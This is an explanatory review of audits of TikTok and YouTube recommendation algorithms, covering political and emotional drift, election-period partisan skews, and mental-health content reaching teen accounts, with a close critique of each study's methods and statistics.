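An account's stance affected how much of a topic it was shown, as well as which side. Accounts seeded with videos debunking the flat earth theory averaged only 8 videos on the subject in 15 days, so nearly all of the 735 flat-earth videos must have gone to the four accounts seeded to favor the theory. Those four were even shown more debunking videos than the accounts seeded with debunking.

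This may be because the accounts skipped every video with the wrong stance after a second or two. If most flat-earth videos on TikTok promote the theory, a debunking account will skip most of what it gets, and those skips will look like a lack of interest in the subject. A real debunker might watch such a video to the end, get annoyed and write a comment. To a recommender that predicts engagement, that behavior could look much like a believer's.

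The accounts also always combined watching with liking and bookmarking, so the results cannot show whether watching alone would have kept politics at the same level. Many people scroll without liking or bookmarking anything, and their feeds might respond more slowly or settle at a lower political share.

The audit also had no baseline for politics. Every account was seeded, so the audit couldn't measure how much politics a new American account would have seen that September. GPT-4.1 sorted each account's videos only into that account's topic, cooking and everything else, so political videos sent to a vaccine account were counted as "everything else". Relabelling those videos could provide a baseline without any new accounts. Until someone does that, the rise in the political accounts can be described as drift, but the net drift is unknown.

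Political videos arrived in bursts of as many as 400 to 500, and the bursts came at the same times for accounts seeded with right-wing videos and accounts seeded with left-wing ones. Because these accounts had opposite histories, the shared timing suggests an outside cause, which could be a big news story, a change at TikTok, or a change in the schedule of the researchers' own software.

### The shift towards left-leaning videos

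Pecher and colleagues found no movement towards the left or right for accounts seeded with content from one political side. Left-seeded and right-seeded accounts received similar amounts of political content, mostly from the side they had been watching, and this mix stayed stable.

The result was different for the four accounts that liked both sides. Their stance balance started at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8, where −1 would mean that every political video leaned left or criticised the right. This means the left-leaning share rose 5 points in nine days, from 85% to 90%, but it was already 35 points above an even split at the start. The paper's very small p-value is for the overall preference for left-leaning videos and doesn't test whether the 5-point rise is real.

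Even if the drift is real, it could arise without TikTok favoring the left. If 85% of the political videos in a feed lean left, an account that likes all of them gives 85 likes to left-leaning videos for every 15 it gives to right-leaning ones. The recommender can then infer a left-wing preference from an account designed to have none. This doesn't explain the initial imbalance, but the researchers suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may have made left-leaning videos more popular. They think an audit would have to run for months to identify a long-term drift.

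The definition of the two sides adds some uncertainty. All the political search terms were about Donald Trump, such as his achievements on one side and his controversies on the other. GPT-4.1 had no neutral category for politics, so a dry news report about a presidential speech had to count as one side or the other. Its instructions also assigned "anything related to Trump" to the supporting side. The content that the audit calls US politics is therefore largely opinion about one president.

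### The 2024 election audit

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found a skew in the opposite direction. It analysed 323 experiments from the 27 weeks before and just after the vote. The researchers started 21 new accounts every week on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each run consisted of one day of training and six days of scrolling, according to their preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). In training, accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. A control group in Georgia skipped the training.

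*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, much of it critical of their own party. The rate of anti-Democratic videos shown to Democratic accounts was 14.2%, while the rate of anti-Republican videos shown to Republican accounts was 5.8%. The researchers built 48 statistical models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts explained the skew, and a large part of it remained in every model.

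In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, co-author Talal Rahwan described the gaps as averages across hundreds of experiments over six months. A gap that doubled during the campaign could produce the same average as a constant one, so these figures don't show whether the gaps changed over time.

The design could still show how recommendations change as an account gets older, at least for a week, by comparing the first day of scrolling with the sixth. Comparing accounts from May with equally old accounts from October would show how recommendations changed between those months. This second comparison would be less reliable than the number of experiments suggests, because the researchers had to discard 244 of their 567 runs and their Texas phones went offline in late July and August, just when Kamala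 Harris was replacing Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate.

The accounts in the earlier audit also gave none of the feedback that kept political content high in the later one. According to Dolan, they watched ten seconds of every recommended video, whatever its subject. They expressed a strong interest for one day and then almost none, so a decline in political content over the following week would indicate how quickly TikTok's recommendations stop reflecting an earlier interest. The 2025 accounts could not test this because they renewed their interests with every like. Neither audit shows what happens to someone who has used TikTok for years. The 2024 researchers say that their bots capture only the earliest stage of a user's time on the platform, and that changes over months or years remain an open question.

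The opposite skews in the two audits could both reflect criticism of whoever is in power doing well on TikTok. In 2024, when a Democrat was president, the excess consisted mainly of attacks on Democrats. By January 2026 a Republican was president, and the excess consisted of videos critical of Trump or otherwise left-leaning. Two audits with such different methods can't establish this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to read either skew as a permanent bias towards one party.

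### More politics or more extreme politics?

The political posts in a feed can become more extreme even if their share of the feed stays the same. The 2025 TikTok audit would have missed such a change because it gave mild criticism of Trump and a call for revolution the same label. Much of the concern about extreme content comes from older research on YouTube.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, followed people who commented on political channels and found that many moved over the years from milder channels to far-right ones. These people chose where to comment, and the recommender was only one possible influence on their choices. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined recommendations made without any viewing history. They could reach the most extreme group of channels through YouTube's suggested channels but not through its suggested videos. Later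 researchers used counterfactual bots to separate the recommender's influence from users' own choices.

Haroon and colleagues (2022) trained 100,000 sock puppets for *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* and reported that recommendations became increasingly radical, especially for right-leaning users. The 2023 journal version was more cautious. Right-leaning accounts got more videos matching their politics as they followed recommendations, but the researchers found no meaningful increase in how extreme the videos were. Channels they classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, became more common as accounts kept following recommendations, but made up at most 2.5% of recommendations.

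Pecher and colleagues cite another YouTube audit, by Ledwich, Zaitsev and Laukemper (2022), in which personalised recommendations tended to lead users to moderate and more popular content. On YouTube Shorts, Cakmak and colleagues found that political content fell with recommendation depth for viewers without a history. Overall, the YouTube audits provide much stronger support for recommendations increasingly matching a user's politics than for recommendations becoming steadily more extreme.

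### German elections in 2026

Several groups have audited TikTok before German elections. In 2024, researchers in Potsdam created 30 profiles of young voters in three eastern states and analysed more than 75,000 videos, as DW reported in *TikTok likely helped far right in German elections*. Their data suggested that content related to the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) reached a much larger audience than that related to other parties.

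The campaign organisation Global Witness tested TikTok before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026. It used eight accounts, one for each combination of two ages, two genders and a left-wing or right-wing history. Wannenmacher (2026), in *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, checked the figures for the fact-checking site Mimikama and confirmed the main result, that TikTok showed seven of the eight accounts more right-wing than left-wing posts. The gap was largest for the account of an 18-year-old man with right-wing interests, which received 64 right-wing posts and 9 left-wing ones. Only the account of an 18-year-old woman with left-wing interests received more left-wing posts, with 19 against 3 right-wing ones.

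Global Witness described the finding as being about far-right content, but its right-wing category included posts by the centre-right CDU and the liberal FDP as well as the AfD. Many of the 64 posts could therefore have come from ordinary conservatives. TikTok objected that eight automated accounts can't represent its users, and that searching for "Sachsen-Anhalt" during set-up had already signalled an interest in politics.

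Each account viewed 25 posts a day for two weeks, about 350 in total, so posts classified as left-wing or right-wing made up about 21% of the feed for the young man with right-wing interests and 6% for the young woman with left-wing interests. These figures cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the share of political posts rose. If it did, the cause could have been the accounts' own viewing or the election campaign rather than TikTok's treatment of the accounts. The accounts stayed for 30 seconds on any post about German politics, which encouraged more such posts, and parties had more reason to post as the vote approached. Global Witness did not run an untrained account, which could have shown the effect of the campaign alone.

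The result also cannot be compared with Global Witness's earlier German test to find a change between elections, because the accounts were set up differently. Nieman Lab reports that Global Witness set up the earlier accounts by following four major parties and their leaders and viewing five posts from each. Those accounts showed an interest in politics without favouring a side, whereas each 2026 account favoured one.

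Records from real users suggest that far less of the feed comes from parties themselves. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Der Siegmund-Faktor* (2026) collected 340 data donations from TikTok users in Saxony-Anhalt and Berlin. In the two weeks before the vote, 1,388 of 572,506 video views (0.2%) were of videos from 197 party-political accounts. That averages about four views per donor out of nearly 1,700, and only 49% of donors saw any. The figure excludes political videos from news outlets, activists and ordinary users, so the total political share was higher.

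Before the 2025 federal election, party accounts had made up about 1% of views. A federal election concerns the whole country and attracts far more campaigning than a state election, so the drop of four-fifths does not mean that TikTok's tendency to recommend political content fell by that much.

A single creator can also change the numbers. More than half of the views of AfD accounts in the donated data went to the personal account of Ulrich Siegmund, the party's lead candidate in Saxony-Anhalt. *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok* (Baack, 2026) reported a similar result from a University of Potsdam study, in which Siegmund had by far the most visible political account. If he had stopped posting in August, the AfD's share of many feeds could have dropped sharply without any change in the recommender or in what users liked.

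The Weizenbaum-Institut now has more than 2,000 donations covering about 47 million views. Some of the donations come from parts of Germany that had no election in 2026, so they can provide the comparison that the sock puppet audits lacked. If political content rose equally in states with and without an election, the state campaigns could not be the main cause.

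## Do recommendations move towards cheerful content?

Researchers have looked for a move towards cheerful content mainly on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos. In the largest audit, Cakmak and colleagues found that the recommendations after a political video were much less political, less angry and more joyful. Most of this change came with the first recommendation, and much of it probably reflects how the researchers chose the starting videos.

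### The YouTube Shorts audit

Keyword searches supplied three sets of starting videos:

- 2,124 Shorts about the South China Sea, where China and several neighbours have competing territorial claims
- 281 Shorts about Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024, posted between 9 and 25 January
- 2,137 general Shorts, found by searching for the names of YouTube's 15 content categories, such as Comedy, Gaming, and News & Politics

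An automated browser opened each starting video and scrolled through a chain of 50 recommendations. It did this three times, staying on each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to 60 seconds in the third. This produced 681,300 recommendations, or 685,842 videos including the starting ones. The total includes repeats, so a popular video that appeared in 100 chains counts 100 times.

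GPT-4o labelled each video using its title and transcript. It rated the video's relevance to the starting topic, classified it as politics, entertainment or "non-entertainment", and labelled its emotion as joy, sadness, anger, fear or neutral.

In the South China Sea chains, relevance to the dispute fell almost to zero at depth 1, and entertainment dominated from then on. The starting videos were mostly neutral or angry. At depth 1, joyful videos became markedly more common and angry and neutral ones rarer, and this trend continued at greater depths. The Taiwan chains also turned mostly to entertainment. Their starting videos contained little anger, so anger could not fall as much, but joy still rose.

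The general chains began with plenty of entertainment and joy, and the emotions in their content stayed stable through all 50 recommendations. The share of political content still fell, from about 0.1 to nearly zero, which Cakmak and colleagues take as a sign that YouTube systematically avoids politics.

### Regression to the mean

A chain of recommendations that starts from a video chosen for being political will usually look less political at the next step because of regression to the mean, even if the recommender does not demote political content.

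Suppose 2% of the Shorts recommended to new viewers are political, whatever they have just watched. A researcher searches for election news and picks 100 starting videos, 95 of them political. On average, 2 of the 100 videos recommended next will be political, so the political share falls from 95% to 2% in one step. Likewise, if 45% of recommendations are joyful but only 10% of the election videos are, the joyful share will rise from 10% to 45%. If the researcher had started with 100 comedy clips, 90 of them joyful, the joyful share would have fallen from 90% to 45%, and the same recommender would seem to be moving viewers away from cheerful content.

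Recommendations often resemble the current video to some extent, which slows the return. In a simple model, $x_d$ is the political share at depth $d$, $\mu$ is the average share, and $r$ is the part of the difference that carries over to the next video:

$$x_{d+1} = \mu + r\,(x_d - \mu)$$

With $r = 0$, the share in the example falls to 2% in one step. With $r = 0.5$, it falls to 48.5%, then to about 25%, then to about 14%. A gradual decline is therefore no stronger evidence of a bias against politics than a sudden one.

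The fall in the general chains looks more convincing because the researchers did not choose those videos for being political, but the starting videos were still more political than Shorts as a whole. News & Politics was one of the 15 search terms, so if every search contributed equally, about 7% of the starting videos came from it and another 7% from Nonprofits & Activism. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (Violot, Elmas and colleagues, 2024) covers 9.9 million Shorts and 6.9 million regular videos posted in 2021 and 2022. News & Politics made up about 1% of those Shorts and 10% of the regular videos. The drop from 10% to nearly zero in the chains is therefore roughly what we would expect if recommendations simply reflected what creators upload. The 1% figure is rough, since some political Shorts are probably in People & Blogs, the default category.

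A later audit from the same research centre, COSMOS at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, shows how easily this pattern can arise. *The Role of YouTube Algorithms and Creator Patterns in Shaping Human Behavior* estimated the physical effort shown in 84,816 Shorts and found that recommendations converged on moderate-intensity activity, whatever the viewer had started with. A return to the average seems a likelier explanation than a YouTube policy of promoting moderate exercise.

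Chains that start from cheerful videos could show whether recommendations favour joy or simply return to the average, and the general dataset already contains many of them. Emotions in that dataset may look stable overall because chains with joyful starts become less joyful while those with angry starts become more joyful. Regrouping the existing chains by the emotion of the starting video would show whether this is happening.

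Even a complete return to the average would not make the ranking neutral, because the ranking helps determine that average. If YouTube shows new viewers far less politics than creators upload, it reduces politics at every step of a recommendation chain. Measuring that reduction requires a baseline to compare the chains with, such as the share of uploaded videos that are political.

### Viewers, advertisements and labels

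The browsers in the audit had no history beyond a single political Short, so they hardly count as the viewers of political content that, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025), the algorithm steers towards entertainment. On ordinary YouTube, Habib and Nithyanand's accounts that kept choosing angry videos got angrier recommendations, so a viewer with a history could still be shown angrier videos even if the default is cheerful. Both political topics in the audit were also foreign news for most people who search in English, and recommendations might stay on domestic politics for longer.

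YouTube may have changed the ranking since the audit. Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* (2025) reported that views of older Shorts had dropped steeply on some channels since about September 2025. If YouTube now favours new uploads, news could appear more often than it did in these chains.

Advertisements affected some of the results. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, ran similar chains and found that engagement dipped at exactly every fifth video when the browser watched for 60 seconds. These videos were advertisements, which YouTube inserted once the browser had a record of watching whatever it was shown. Advertisements are rarely angry. If 20% of ordinary recommendations were angry and no advertisements were, an advertisement in every fifth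 place would lower the overall share to 16% without any change in what the recommender selected. Advertisements can't explain the jump at depth 1, which also occurred with 3-second and 15-second viewing, but they make the later part of the 60-second chains hard to interpret.

The emotion labels are the weakest part of the measurement. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 61.5% of a set of Reddit comments and 72.4% of a set of everyday dialogues, an average of about 67%, compared with about 85% for topics. Cakmak and colleagues had no labelled Shorts to test it on. Dagtas and colleagues found that most of the Shorts they collected had music and no speech, so for many videos GPT-4o may have had little more than a title to work from. It could have labelled a dance clip "joyful" just because the title contained an exclamation mark and a party emoji.

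As the chains moved from news to entertainment, the kind of text being labelled changed, and the error rate may have changed with it. The direction of the result has some support from a different labeller. Dagtas and colleagues ran a smaller model, trained specifically to recognise emotions, on titles and descriptions, and also found more joy and less anger. The anger score fell from around 0.3 to just under 0.2.

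### Does watching for longer matter?

Cakmak and colleagues conclude that watch time has no meaningful effect on relevance to the starting topic, but also that longer watching led to more sustained drift. These conclusions are compatible because they rest on different measures. Relevance was already close to zero at depth 1 in all three conditions, which left almost no room for watch time to make a difference. The "sustained drift" refers mainly to shifts in topic beyond the tenth recommendation in the 60-second condition, which is also where the advertisements appeared. The second conclusion may therefore reflect YouTube's advertising schedule more than its recommendations.

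The design also made watch time a poor signal of interest, because a browser that watches a naval patrol video and a cat video for 60 seconds each shows no preference between them. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) made watch time depend on relevance in one of its two conditions. In that condition, GPT-4o rated each title's relevance from 0 to 2, and the browser watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds accordingly. In the other, the browser skipped every video after 3 seconds. Each chain's score was the total relevance of 50 recommendations, so a chain that stayed highly relevant throughout would score about 100.

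| Starting topic | Skipping everything | Watching relevant videos longer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 | 97% |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 | 151% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 | 24% |
| South China Sea | 5.06 | 5.75 | 14% |

Watch time clearly affected recommendations for the broad topics but had little effect for the South China Sea, which supplied most of the political chains in the larger audit. Dagtas and colleagues infer that the algorithm responds less to interest in detailed or complex subjects. A simpler explanation is that the browser could signal interest only when a relevant video appeared. If hardly any Shorts about the South China Sea came up, the browser skipped nearly everything in both conditions and sent YouTube nearly the same signals.

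Even the best score in the table corresponds to an average relevance of only about 0.3 out of 2, so most videos in these chains still had little or no connection to Russia. A logged-in user who likes, comments and returns the next day would send far stronger signals than the browser did.

### Long videos change more slowly

Dagtas and colleagues' other study compared Shorts with long videos, again starting from videos about the South China Sea. For long videos, they collected the top five suggestions beside each video, then the top five beside each of those, and so on for a few steps. Anger declined in titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments. Joy rose gradually in the videos' text and more clearly in the comments. On Shorts, the rise in joy began with the first recommendation and was almost five times as large as for long videos.

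Neutral content increased in the titles, descriptions and transcripts of long videos but decreased on Shorts. For long videos, "calmer" describes the change at least as well as "more cheerful".

Average toxicity stayed close to zero in both formats but rose slightly with depth. The researchers attribute the rise to a small number of much more toxic videos and conclude that YouTube accepts toxicity in exchange for engagement. Regression to the mean could also explain the rise, since videos about maritime law probably contain fewer insults than the average YouTube video.

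Differences between the formats make a sudden change more likely on Shorts than in the suggestions beside long videos. Those suggestions depend partly on the current video. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* that YouTube's algorithm prioritises content similar to what the user is currently watching. In the simple model above, this means that $r$ is higher for long videos and recommendations return to the average more slowly. The average is probably also more political for long videos, judging by the uploads that Violot and colleagues counted.

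The COSMOS comparison also used different long and short starting videos, rather than two versions of the same content. Jiang, Arya and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Long Story Short* by using news organisations that publish long and short versions of the same content. They collected 50,000 pairs of recommendations from political and non-political starting videos and reported fundamental differences between the long- and short-video algorithms. Because the starting videos were matched by subject and publisher, differences between them are much less likely to explain this result.

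### What the pictures show

*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) examines images from Shorts because titles and transcripts miss much of what happens in a short video. The researchers started with 500 Shorts about the South China Sea and 500 general ones, followed each for ten recommendations, and extracted almost 30,000 keyframes, which are still images that capture important moments in a video. One model wrote captions for the keyframes. Another turned the keyframes and captions into lists of numbers, with similar content getting similar numbers, and the researchers plotted these on a two-dimensional map.

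The South China Sea videos began as a tight cluster, but their recommendations scattered widely. The variance of the images rose from 4.2 to 89.1, compared with a rise from 12.9 to 59.7 for general content. The captions showed the same pattern. This supports the finding that recommendation chains leave the original topic, without relying on GPT-4o's labels.

The South China Sea cluster started out tight because the researchers had built it from searches on a single subject, so it was likely to spread out more. That doesn't explain why its recommendations ended up more scattered than the general ones. If both sets of chains had returned fully to the same average mix, their final spreads should have been similar. Perhaps some of the South China Sea recommendations still showed ships and maps while others showed ordinary entertainment. The variances are only a rough guide, because the mapping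 method preserves which items are close neighbours better than it preserves large distances.

The keyframe study did not measure emotion, so it cannot show whether the images became more cheerful. It also pooled the ten recommendations, and its results therefore don't show at which step the images changed. An earlier paper by Cakmak and Agarwal, *Unpacking Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts by Analyzing Thumbnails*, used captions of the preview images and also found a move from serious subjects to entertainment.

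### A single jump or a gradual change?

On Shorts, most of the move towards cheerful content happens at the first recommendation, where relevance drops sharply and entertainment takes over. Joy keeps rising after that in the South China Sea chains, so some of the drift is gradual. *Multimodal Analysis of Content Drift and Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Recommendations* (Cakmak, 2026), a dissertation covering both Shorts and long videos, describes the drift as cumulative, which fits the long videos better.

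The jump happens before YouTube could have learned much about the viewer, so the first step mostly reflects the difference between a researcher's search results and YouTube's default feed for new viewers. Measuring drift from depth 1 to depth 50 would exclude that difference.

Real viewing sessions also become less political, although the reasons may differ. Penn CSSLab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* describes research by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which all six categories of news and political content became less frequent as sessions went on. People choose many of those videos themselves, and someone who opens YouTube for the news may want music afterwards.

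### Joy or popular entertainment?

The results fit a preference for popular entertainment better than a preference for joy. In the general chains, views, likes and comments rose sharply after the first recommendation, but joy did not. Cakmak and colleagues point out that joy was already common in these chains, so it had less room to rise. But many of the videos were neutral, and a recommender that favoured joy could have replaced them with joyful ones.

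Popularity can also regress to the mean. In the chains of long videos about the South China Sea, Dagtas and colleagues found that views, likes and comments also rose with depth, though more gradually than on Shorts. Some of the increase in the political chains may therefore come from starting with little-watched videos about a maritime dispute. The increase in the general chains is harder to explain this way.

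TikTok also seems to treat mainstream subjects differently. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found that it recommended more and more similar videos to users who showed an interest in food or beauty care. For war and mental health, the study found no evidence that TikTok led users into extreme content. Food and beauty videos are often cheerful, but they are also popular, and none of these audits compared joyful and joyless videos with the same number of views. If joyful videos were still recommended more often in that comparison, the case that recommenders favour joy itself would be much stronger.

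## Do recommendations move towards anger and other negative content?

YouTube's recommendations become angrier for an account that keeps choosing angry videos, but there is much less evidence that they do so for viewers in general. The most detailed results come from Habib and Nithyanand's audit, in which accounts chose videos by emotion. Audits of sad and depressive videos on TikTok also found that the direction in which recommendations drifted depended on what an account watched.

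### Accounts with an emotional preference

Habib and Nithyanand ran 560 signed-in YouTube accounts. Each started from one video about fitness, gaming or news, or one picked at random from all of YouTube, and took 100 steps. At each step, the researchers requested 20 suggestions, scored their transcripts and added the best match to the account's watch history. They ignored videos without an English transcript.

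Each account followed one of seven rules for choosing the best match:

- **Anger:** the most words and phrases associated with anger
- **Grievance:** the most words linked to sadness or grievance
- **Group identification:** the most pronouns such as "we" and "they"
- **Negative tone:** the most negative score from a program that rates sentiment
- **Positive tone:** the most positive score from the same program
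- **Letter "h":** the highest proportion of that letter
- **Control:** a random choice

One account for each rule started from the same video, so differences between them should come from the videos they chose. The accounts added videos to their histories through an internal YouTube interface without playing them, and sent no likes, comments or skips. In a check with six other accounts, suggestions from this interface were about as similar to the desktop site's as two sets from the same source were to each other.

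The letter "h" is a test for meaningless preferences. YouTube learns which videos go together from what its users watch, and presumably nobody looks for videos with many h's.

The preprint that Habib and Nithyanand posted in January 2025 still contains placeholder letters in place of a few numbers. It also gives the number of starting videos per category as eight in one place and ten in another, but only ten fits the total of 560 accounts.

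### How much angrier were the suggestions?

The table shows how far the average score of the suggestions exceeded that of the control accounts. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Rule | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 138% | 271% | 116% | 90% |
| Grievance | (60%) | 163% | 148% | (61%) |
| Group identification | 84% | 74% | 65% | 55% |
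| Negative tone | 77% | 46% | 55% | (24%) |
| Positive tone | 49% | 41% | (4%) | 46% |
| Letter "h" | (32%) | (27%) | (25%) | 20% |

These are averages over the whole run, so they measure a gap between accounts, not a change over time. The percentages also depend heavily on the baseline. Workout videos probably contain few angry words, so if one account's videos had one per thousand and another's had nearly four, the difference would be about 271%, but the second account's videos would still be fairly mild.

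The rules are easier to compare when the gaps are measured in standard deviations. The gap from choosing videos by anger was 0.73 in news, 1.11 in fitness and 0.80 in gaming, which is two to four times the gap for the letter "h". When the starting videos were drawn at random from the whole site, the gap was 0.48 for both anger and the letter "h", and 0.53 for positive tone. So the evidence that YouTube responds especially strongly to anger comes only from the three topical categories.

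Habib and Nithyanand's text is inconsistent with their table on positive tone. They write that it had "limited or no reinforcement" in categories like fitness and news, but the table shows significant rises of 41% and 49% there. The exception is gaming, where it rose 4%. Gaming is also the category they name in their closing discussion, so the earlier sentence is probably a mistake. A reader who relied on it would conclude that YouTube reinforces only negative emotions, but positive tone rose significantly in three of the four categories.

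The selection of suggested videos changed more than their order, which changed very little. Angrier videos tended to appear higher in the lists shown to angry accounts, but the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, though Habib and Nithyanand call the relationship strong.

YouTube doesn't need to detect anger to produce these results. One of the gaming videos in the audit was a scathing review of a game about Gollum. An account that started there and always picked the angriest suggestion might move on to other scathing reviews, perhaps by the same channel. YouTube could then recommend more of them because the same people watch them. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge that they can't fully separate an emotional preference from a preference for certain creators or subtopics.

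### Does the effect grow and persist?

The regression on depth estimates a starting gap and an extra drift per step, and it gives a different ranking of the emotions from the percentages above. The last column extends each straight line to 100 steps.

| Rule | Gap at the start | Extra drift per step | Gap after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.925 | 0.005 | 1.425 |
| Grievance | 0.699 | 0.004 | 1.099 |
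| Group identification | 1.040 | 0.004 | 1.440 |
| Negative tone | 0.913 | 0.002 (not significant) | 1.113 |
| Positive tone | 0.434 | 0.006 | 1.034 |
| Letter "h" | 0.233 | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.433 |

Positive tone had the steepest slope. Its gap more than doubled over the run, while the gap for anger grew by about half and the gap for negative tone did not grow significantly. The paper gives no margins of error for these slopes, so the difference between 0.006 and 0.005 may be due to chance. The regression shows that negative preferences had a larger effect from the beginning, but it does not support the idea that they grow stronger over time while positive ones do not.

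The effect of the accounts' histories alone was much smaller, according to the test that used the same fixed videos for every account. For news videos, the angry accounts' suggestions scored 14% higher on anger than the controls' did, compared with 138% for the videos that the accounts had chosen themselves. Anger rose by 6% for gaming videos and 7% for random videos, but neither rise was significant. Group identification persisted most consistently, with significant rises of 10% to 15% in all three categories, followed by negative tone, with rises of 6% to 12%. Positive tone rose by 13% for random videos and 6% for news. The rises for the letter "h" were about 2% and not significant. The paper reports no results from this test for fitness, the category in which anger had risen most.

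It is less clear whether the difference also grew. Compared with the controls, the angry accounts' suggestions grew clearly angrier for news videos but hardly at all for random ones. Negative tone increased slightly but significantly in every category for the accounts that preferred it, with slopes of 0.002 or 0.003, but the controls had the same slopes for news and random videos. Positive tone had no significant slope in the accounts that preferred it. The audit therefore supports a lasting difference for several preferences, but it supports growth due to an account's history alone mainly for anger in news videos.

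### The current video and the learned profile

For every video an account chose, Habib and Nithyanand also requested recommendations without signing in. They expected these contextual recommendations to fit the account's preference less well, because YouTube had no history to base them on.

Personalised suggestions usually fitted the preferences in the emotional rules less well than logged-out suggestions did. In 20 comparisons, covering five rules in each of four categories, the logged-out suggestions fitted significantly better in 14 and the personalised ones in two, which were grievance and negative tone in news. For anger, the personalised suggestions scored 6% to 9% lower in every category.

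One likely reason is that an angry video leads to more videos like it when YouTube has no other information about the viewer. With a signed-in account, YouTube can also base recommendations on the topics and creators in the account's history, which can leave fewer places for videos similar to the current one. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that YouTube may also adjust personalised lists afterwards to add variety or novelty. The difference may have been so small because the history in this audit consisted almost entirely of videos chosen for anger. An ordinary viewer's history of music, recipes and football might reduce the anger in recommendations more.

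The current video therefore seems to matter much more than the learned profile. Someone who deletes their watch history and then opens another angry video would probably get suggestions at least as angry as before. If a user with an angry history opens a calm video, the suggestions would be mostly calm, with somewhat more anger than a user without that history would see. This also limits what YouTube could achieve by discarding a user's emotional preferences, since even logged-out recommendations reflect the anger in the current video.

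### Sad and depressive videos on TikTok

TikTok plays one video after another, so users can only keep watching or move on, whereas on YouTube they can choose from a list. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes how much watching or skipping videos changed the recommendations for three accounts, which researchers in France had registered as belonging to 13-year-olds. In July and August 2025, a researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest.

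All three accounts received some sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly everything in the feeds was about mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours of use. The researcher did not like or share anything. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the data, told Northeastern University's news site that the only signal was which videos the researcher watched or skipped.

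TikTok says it has measures to keep feeds from concentrating on subjects such as sadness and loneliness. In its 2024 risk assessment, which Amnesty International quotes, TikTok acknowledges that concentrated content can cause harm even when each video complies with the rules. There was no obvious interruption in the three accounts' feeds, but each account ran for only three or four hours, whereas the brief exploration that Pecher and colleagues saw in political feeds came on the third and sixth days.

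An earlier round of the research, published in 2023, gave similar results. According to EDRi's *TikTok's 'For You' feed risks pushing children and young people*, more than half of the videos shown between 3 and 20 minutes into the manual test were about mental health struggles. That round covered Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, so comparing it with the French test can't show whether TikTok changed in between.

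Amnesty International also copied one French account's viewing history onto new accounts, stopping after 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos. It used two accounts for each length, and two others that watched only harmless videos. It then collected 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that collecting them would not affect the feed. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Videos about self-harm had a weaker effect on recommendations.

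Amnesty International overstates this when it describes TikTok as multiplying the share of sad content, because the 4.9% counts every video in the history equally, including those the account skipped. Suppose an account watches 5 sad videos out of 100 for 40 seconds each and leaves the other 95 after 2 seconds. Sad videos then take up 200 of its 390 seconds, or 51%. For a recommender that learns from watch time, 13% would be a low share of sad videos after such a history. The accounts that watched harmless videos are a better comparison than the 4.9%.

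*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested what happens to someone who ignores sad content, which can't be learned from three accounts that all seek it out. The study used 30 new American accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help or advice. Each account watched 14 of the search results and then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day.

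All the accounts started at a similar level, with sensitive content in 31% to 36% of their videos. What happened next depended on how they watched:

- Accounts that stayed an extra 25 seconds on mental health videos and skipped the rest rose to about 42% by the seventh day.
- Accounts that gave every video six to eight seconds dropped on the second day and then stayed at 15% to 19%.
- Accounts that skipped mental health videos and watched the rest fell to between 8% and 12%, and received more dance videos instead.

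Jamie and colleagues infer from the remaining videos that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. Their design can't establish that, because every account began with a search. Errors by the labelling software could also explain many of these videos. In a sample of 100 videos, the software flagged every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. This implies that it wrongly flagged at least 8% of the unrelated videos. By the software's count, mental health videos made up 11% to 13% of what the skipping accounts saw. At an 8% error rate, a measured 12% would correspond to a true share of only about 4%.

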